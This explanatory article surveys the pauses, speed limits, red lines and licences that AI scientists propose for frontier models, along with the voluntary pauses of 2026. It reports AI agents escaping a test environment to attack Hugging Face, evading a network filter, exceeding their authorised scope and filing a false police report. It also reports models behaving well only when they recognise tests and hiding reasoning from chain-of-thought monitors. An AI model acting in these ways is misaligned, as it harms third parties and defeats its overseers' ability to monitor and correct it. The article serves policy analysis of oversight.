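# Technical and Institutional Safeguards That AI Scientists Propose Alongside Regulation

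## What the scientists propose besides regulation

Since 2023, several of the most prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have asked governments to regulate the most advanced AI systems. Scientists at the companies that build those systems have joined them. Besides legislation, they usually propose specific ways to slow or stop AI development, isolate dangerous systems from outside networks, monitor the companies, or build the systems differently from the start.

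Scientists propose other safeguards because regulation does not enforce itself. A law can forbid a company to run a dangerous system, but somebody must still notice that the company is running one, and somebody must be able to switch it off. Noticing is difficult. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that a model the American company Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, and that the company found out two months later. Anthropic had full access to its own systems, and a regulator that depended on its reports could not have known any sooner.

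### Terms

A safeguard is any technical device or institutional arrangement meant to slow, stop, contain or monitor the development or use of AI. Examples include a company rule that delays the use of a new model, an outside inspector who works in the company's offices, and a computer room without an internet connection.

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer produces such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip carries out. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers,"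 AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio claimed that most compute now goes into training future models rather than using existing ones, and that the need to stop is most acute in training.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users want. Bengio compares today's training to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then trying to enforce the speed limit with roadside detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. He says models already behave well when they recognise a test, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on testing.

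Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) cites Anthropic's own count that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper, written by Hinton, Bengio and others, including scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warns of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, and years of progress take months or less, but it does not treat this as certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of the paper, lists hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research among the obstacles the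 paper acknowledges.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the more mundane view of some observers, who compare AI tools in human-led research to the earlier move from paper to digital spreadsheets. The dispute matters for safeguards because it affects how quickly authorities must act. If progress accelerates as the September paper warns it could, an authority that needs six months to act on a finding will be acting on a system that its developer replaced long before.

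### Before a law, behind a law, instead of a law

Developers can adopt safeguards before a law requires them. An open letter of October 2026 asks developers to contain dangerous models now while governments work on formal oversight. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period between the end of an advanced model's training and the model's first use in research on later models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants federal law to require 60 to 90 days. It is unclear when such a law might come. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI but that what form the effort will take remains unclear.

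Safeguards can also help an authority enforce a law. The GovAI paper suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. The authority could not establish a breach without knowing how fast capabilities were growing, so the paper also proposes auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on the pace of progress and the extent of automated research.

A safeguard can also take the place of a law. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. CNA noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. InfoCom reported that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing away from its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk.

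The same safeguard can serve in each of these ways. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic because the company lets them in, and Amodei's proposal would write such access into law. The evaluators' daily work might hardly change, but they would have a legal basis for staying if the company asked them to leave. A voluntary stopgap also carries a political risk, because if it appears to work, opponents of legislation can argue that no law is needed.

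### Who makes the proposals

Hinton, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) cites that figure in its report on his plan to take a colleague's warning of an AI takeover to a group of government leaders in November 2026. Such estimates are personal judgements, as there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

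Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, wants companies, governments and employees to stop the development of ever more capable systems, though he considers the right form of a slowdown open to discussion. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he described the statement as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense. But the text, which the Center for AI Safety reprinted in its newsletter, calls for a "prohibition" until certain conditions hold.

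Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, extends the group's reach beyond the West. In 2023, he, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Much of the American debate concerns what Washington should do, but a developer in China can ignore U.S. laws.

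The company scientists include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of public benefit; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence. Legg signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Pachocki and Clark signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal by employees of AI companies for tools to slow development if that becomes necessary. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists Sutskever as a signer too. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out that the appeal does not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei, who also signed, has since argued for a slower pace but calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,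 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026), while Bengio would slow development now.

It is uncertain how representative any of these scientists are. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that company and academic scientists disagreed about explosive growth. Nearly all of the 25 favoured transparency, but they disagreed about red lines, which prohibit certain capabilities or uses outright. The sample is small, but it suggests that transparency for AI companies has wider support than prohibitions.

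LeCun rejects the premise that AI threatens catastrophe. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before they were invented, and said that AI models could neither plan nor really reason, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* (2023). In September 2026, by then head of AMI Labs, he told an audience in Paris that large language models, the technology behind today's frontier systems, are very limited and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026).

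LeCun's claim about planning has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he blames human failure, saying that the operators had not isolated the environment properly and that the agents did what their designers had built them to do. In the same exchange he called Amodei delusional. Yet he is closer to Hinton and Bengio on the remedy than his tone suggests, because they are asking for better isolation, among other things.

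### What each group stands to gain

Company scientists earn their living from the technology they warn about. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the share sale made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires, CBS News reported. Employment also limits what they can say. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Pachocki and Clark signed the GovAI paper in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic.

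Critics also say these scientists and their employers want rules because rules burden rivals. LeCun accused AI sceptics in 2023 of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", and in October 2026 he said he worried more about large firms' influence over regulation than about extinction. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Rules can put rivals at a disadvantage because a rich company can absorb the cost of tests, audits and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer, and a company that already follows a practice loses little when the law requires it of everyone.

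In October 2023, TIME put this charge to two of the academics, in relation to licences for future models. Bengio called it a "completely false argument" because the burden would fall only on developers of the largest and most capable models. Russell replied that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, and that tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants still open each year. Bengio's answer works for small firms that stay small, but less well for those trying to reach the frontier, and cafe permits are a poor guide to the cost of entry there.

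The demand for binding rules is weak evidence of bad faith, though. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in its title. All of them would be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by racing whatever its rivals do, so they all race. A company would therefore ask for rules that bind its competitors whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted to hobble them. The details of Amodei's outline are better evidence of motive. It leaves companies liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the new rules, and it lets individual states pass stricter laws. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

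Other companies have interests that conflict with regulation. A July 2026 letter signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, defended open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed later, and Willison noted that Anthropic did not.

The academics also have interests at stake. Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing an alternative to the leading companies' models, and its research would gain standing if governments required systems of that kind. The organisation behind the International Dialogues takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but the chief executive and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, have signed statements from the Dialogues. LeCun promotes an architecture that he presents as a better route to intelligent machines than language models, which his competitors build.

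### The public calls, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, open letter from the Future of Life Institute
- May 2023: *Statement on AI Risk*, from the Center for AI Safety
- October 2023: *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, paper by 24 experts
- October 2023: statement of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford
- March 2024: statement of the second International Dialogue, Beijing
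- May 2024: *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, in the journal *Science*
- June 2024: open letter by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind
- September 2024: statement of the third International Dialogue, Venice
- July 2025: statement of the International Dialogue in Shanghai
- September 2025: *Global Call for AI Red Lines*
- October 2025: *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute
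- March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*
- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, essay by Dario Amodei
- 28 September 2026: the GovAI paper on automated AI research
- 13 October 2026: open letter by about 400 scientists on containment
- 30 November 2026: second essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*
- 30 November 2026: *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which therandomarchivist (2026) satirised in *We Did Warn You*

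### Four questions for every safeguard

The proposals differ so much in kind that a comparison needs fixed points. Four questions apply to all of them.

1. Who detects a breach? It may be the developer, an outside evaluator, a government agency or a device inside the chips. A watcher whom the developer can mislead or shut out will detect little.
2. Who decides to act? The person who sees a danger often has no authority to do anything about it.
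3. What does the safeguard stop, physically or legally? Pulling out a network cable works on the machine itself. An order to end a training run works only once somebody obeys it.
4. What happens if a developer refuses? The consequence may be a fine, a cut in the supply of chips, a court order, or nothing.

Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors illustrates these questions. The company's own staff would be most likely to detect an early use, perhaps with help from the evaluators inside the company, and its management would decide what to do. The wait restricts only this use, and the model stays on the company's machines throughout, ready to run. If Anthropic drops the wait under pressure from a competitor, no outside party can require the company to keep it.

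Amodei's legislative version would transfer at least some control over detection and decisions from the company to independent evaluators with employee-like access and to a government with power to block unsafe models. It would hold back the same thing, but for longer. A company that refused would break the law, and the consequences would depend on the penalty Congress had set and on whether any agency could reach the machines.

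## Pausing and slowing AI development

Anthropic's 14-day wait delays one use of each new model while the company continues to train and sell models. Signatories of the March 2023 open letter wanted every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Both count as slowing AI down, and arguments about "a pause" often remain unresolved because the two sides mean different kinds of pause.

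### What stops and what continues

The March 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a fixed-term pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Hundreds of AI experts and technology entrepreneurs signed it, according to Wired's report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Companies could have kept selling existing models, training weaker ones and doing safety research during the pause, but no major laboratory adopted it.

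The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can develop it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. Developers could continue all work short of superintelligence, including training larger models. In practice, an authority would have to stop them before they reached that point, because nobody knows beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligent system.

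Pacing means deliberately holding AI progress below the speed that is technically possible. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures from company employees when it appeared in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It asked only for the means to pace AI, saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Granting everything it asked for would not stop AI development. Two months later, Amodei (2026) described pacing more specifically in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

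A speed limit caps how far capabilities may rise in a given period. GovAI lists it among the requirements that governments could set for continued development. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions a monthly version alongside enforced pauses at particular capability levels. Developers could keep working up to the cap but would have to postpone any training that took a model past it. Amodei also calls his proposed waiting period a speed limit, but it restricts what a company does with a finished model without limiting how much better the next one may be.

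### How AI research could speed itself up

The GovAI paper's case for a speed limit depends on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems helps build the next. Progress in chips feeds back slowly because factories take years to build, but a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. The paper therefore focuses on software.

OpenAI alone could run enough AI models to do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, if the models matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. The company can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate comes from dividing the first figure by the second, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

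More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. The paper models this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

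Ho and Whitfill, whose historical estimates the paper uses, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The calculation is uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so r may be too high because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r too low. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence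 suggests that compute constraints would prevent software alone from producing an explosion. Training runs, which can take three months or more, might also slow the loop.

The acceleration observed so far is much smaller. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The 17-month figure describes what would happen if AI systems did all the research without any obstacles.

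GovAI still wants governments to prepare their tools before an explosion starts. Besides a cap on capability growth, the paper suggests making further development conditional on safety measures, such as close monitoring of automated research. Authorities and data-centre operators could also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting down a whole site. The paper warns that a badly drafted mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

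### A speed limit worked through

The paper does not specify a cap, so any example has to use its own numbers. One possible index is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GovAI notes that this horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

Suppose a law restored the earlier pace. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every three months multiplies it by 16. A company whose best model had a horizon of 10 hours on 1 January could reach 33 hours by the end of the year, compared with 160 hours at the recent pace. If it kept to the recent pace, it would reach the 33-hour limit in early June and have to hold back for almost seven months.

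To enforce this, an independent evaluator would need access to every new model, including those a company uses only internally, because these do the research. The evaluator would run each model repeatedly on tasks that people had already completed against the clock and find the task length at which it failed half the time. Long tasks make this expensive, since skilled people must first spend days on each one. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 33-hour ceiling would therefore be above the range that anyone can measure well, and a company accused of exceeding it could reasonably dispute the result.

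A company could also cheat by training a model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test, or by submitting it without the software tools that make it most useful and adding them afterwards. It could rush out a strong model just before the law took effect to start from a higher baseline. Surprise tests and access to training records would help against these tricks.

Efficiency is harder to deal with, because a company could exploit it without breaking the rule. A company that reached its ceiling in June could spend the rest of the year making the model ten times cheaper to run. The time horizon would not change, but the company could run ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips. In GovAI's equation, this has the same effect as improving the model, so the loop the cap was supposed to restrain would continue. A workable speed limit would have to account for both a model's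 abilities and the cost of running it, and GovAI admits that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

The law would also have to specify whether it limits each company's growth separately or sets one ceiling for all of them. If each company may multiply its own score by 3.3, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the law lasts. A common ceiling would let the others catch up, which is fairer to them but gives the leader a reason to oppose it.

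### The case for a coordinated pause

A speed limit assumes that development can safely continue at some pace. Supporters of a pause doubt this, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems that companies may build within a few years could cause catastrophic harm if they are misaligned.
2. Nobody can yet align such systems reliably, or reliably tell when they are misaligned.
3. More time would let researchers solve these problems.
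4. No company will take enough time alone, because its rivals would overtake it.
5. The leading developers can agree to stop together and can check on one another.

If all of this is true, the developers should stop together until safety research has caught up.

Forecasts of catastrophe come largely from people who build AI systems. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. LeCun rejects such forecasts. But a pause can be justified without certainty about these forecasts if the risk is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

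Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives better evidence that alignment remains unsolved. OpenAI's main method for catching misaligned behaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less, because models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His account is more credible than a general warning because he has little to gain from saying that his company's main safety tool is becoming less reliable.

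Whether more time would help depends on what researchers could do with it. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models offer plenty to learn from, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Pachocki's history of the field, the most useful safety methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, grew out of work on more capable models, which suggests that researchers limited to today's models might eventually run out of new things to learn. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even two years would be far too short. He thinks that making the risk very small would take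 many years of slower development.

If Amodei's estimate is right, the United States could perhaps pause without China by giving up part of its technical lead, but it could not if Lifland's is right.

### Why each company keeps racing

The table below illustrates the companies' prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to company A, and the second is its value to company B. These values include everything the companies care about, from profit to safety.

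| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by slowing down too and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by slowing down and 4 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 4 each, although they would each have got 8 by slowing down together.

Unlike a promise to slow down, a penalty can change the companies' payoffs. Whatever the other company does, racing is worth 2 points more than slowing down, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2 points. A fine of 4 points works only if the regulator catches more than half of all breaches, while a fine of 10 works if it catches more than one in five. Better verification therefore allows smaller penalties, but no fine works if the regulator detects no breaches.

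The companies may also be wrong about their own payoffs. If the risk of disaster made racing alone worth 7 instead of 10, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top" would change the payoffs through the market. He says recruits, and sometimes customers, reward responsible practices, so competitors copy them. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which suggests the effect exists. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead.

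Bengio replies to the companies that they could slow down now. The table partly supports him. A company that slows down alone loses 2 points, but that does not make slowing down impossible, and the company can resume if its rival refuses to follow. It may also be that only a few companies have to agree. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he agrees with Amodei on the need to pace development, so the leaders of both companies publicly favour it.

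An agreement between the companies could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). But state lawmakers cannot promise immunity from federal competition law, so the companies would still need the federal government's help.

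### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that China would keep developing AI during a pause. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this is an objection to an American pause, and that Amodei has not said whether he would want one that included everybody. Lifland would have American companies pause first, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Neither government has shown much interest. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The objection is strong against a long pause by one country, but much weaker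 against a delay of a few months that would still leave America ahead.

Another worry is that a pause only postpones progress, which then comes in a sudden jump. Chip factories keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas during the pause, so when training resumes, companies can use larger computers and better methods. Lifland estimates that if a company delays the main training of its next model by six weeks but continues its research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks his model somewhat understates the effect. The usual reply is that a pause should cover research too. That would be much harder to check, because a large training run occupies a data centre for months, while research consists of many small experiments. Limiting the rate of progress after a pause would address the jump directly, but only if that rate could be measured.

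A pause could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to a great many deaths. Supporters of a pause can answer that existing models would remain in use. If most compute goes into training future models, as Bengio claims, stopping that training could free much of it for medicine and science. This would reduce the number of deaths but not eliminate them, since some cures may need better models than we have.

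Pachocki thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to protect infrastructure against other AI systems, but he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Defenders can already do a good deal with the models they have, and he wants them to use the best available ones now to secure critical systems.

Finally, somebody has to decide when a pause ends. The conditions in the superintelligence statement look reasonable, but its ban could last indefinitely because it waits for broad agreement among scientists, and LeCun and Hinton have disagreed about the danger for years. A six-month pause avoids this problem by ending on a fixed date, whether or not the safety problems have been solved. Pachocki prefers safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Developers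 would support their claims with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lifland's group considers this the wrong method for now and would rather limit the computing power used for AI research. Lifland accepts that a government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects disputed judgements under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

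### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, which gives a rough idea of what voluntary pauses achieve.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for models that the company meant to deploy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) credited with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. The pause may have made the training safer, but it did not keep a much stronger model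 off the market for long.

OpenAI's September pause was broader: the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press instead connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed U.S. government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because the company judges its own confidence, outsiders cannot tell from this condition whether the pause should still be in effect.

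That same month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The decision concerned the model's release, and a shelved model remains on the company's computers.

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In the autumn it delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

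| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who judged when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning for deployment; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Agent evaded a network filter, or agents probed government sites | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | No date set | OpenAI |
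| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Public release | No date set | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Incidents in its own cybersecurity tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, autumn | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic |

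Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's autumn delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's evaluators might be able to confirm the dates if their access includes training schedules. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

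The autumn delay may have been useful even though Lifland estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This partly answers his own question about what anyone would do with extra time. But these fixes are a reason to spend more on security, which a company could also do without delaying a model.

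The 14-day wait should slow capabilities more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland is more forgiving, partly because the wait gives Anthropic practice in a technique it could later extend. The wait also exempts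 alignment, security and safety work. Much of that work overlaps with making models more capable, so Anthropic has considerable freedom to decide what the rule forbids.

In 2026, by contrast, the U.S. government imposed restrictions that companies could not simply choose to drop. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But these measures restricted access to finished models, whereas Bengio and the signatories of the 2023 letter want to stop the training of new ones.

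## Red lines, thresholds and licences

A general pause stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and many of the scientists therefore want a conditional one. A red line forbids an outcome outright, such as an AI system breaking into computers on its own. A threshold is a measured level of capability that triggers a duty, such as securing a model's weights once the model succeeds at a certain share of test attacks. A licensing requirement forbids an activity, such as training a frontier model, until the developer has shown an authority that it is safe.

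### One capability under each rule

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, and evaluators have built 100 simulated company networks to test whether it can break in without human help. (These numbers are invented.)

If the law contains only a red line against AI systems breaking into real networks, the developer can train and sell the model until a break-in happens, and must then shut it down. If the law instead sets a threshold of 20 test networks, and the model breaks into 25 in March, halfway through training, the developer must secure the weights, restrict access and inform the authority before it continues training, even though the model has not harmed anyone. Under a licence, the developer would have had to present its evidence in January, and the authority could have refused permission before the model existed.

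| | Red line | Threshold | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | An AI system breaks into a real network | The model breaks into 20 test networks | Before training starts |
| What the developer must do | Shut down every copy | Secure the weights, restrict access, report | Show that training and release are safe |
| What the authority must prove if the developer refuses | The model carried out the attack | The model passed the threshold | The developer had no licence |
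| What happens if nobody tests the model | Nothing, until an attack | Nothing | The developer may not start |

Even a developer can take days to trace an attack to its own model. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An authority enforcing a licence would only have to show that a company was training a frontier model without permission. But it would have to examine every frontier model, including those that would never have caused trouble.

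### The red lines on offer

At the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in October 2023, the scientists called for red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They drew up the lines five months later in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that AI systems must not be able to copy or upgrade themselves without a person's explicit approval and help. Systems also must not act to increase their power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They must not be able to "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", as Silicon UK quotes the statement. Finally, they must not mislead their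 creators about how likely they are to cross any of the other lines.

The line on power concerns what a system does, while the line on cyberattacks concerns what it is able to do. A rule against attacks would let a developer keep a model that could break into a bank, provided that it never does, whereas a rule against the ability would prohibit the model itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls its version "behavioural red lines" and applies them to harmful uses by people as well as to harmful behaviour by the systems themselves.

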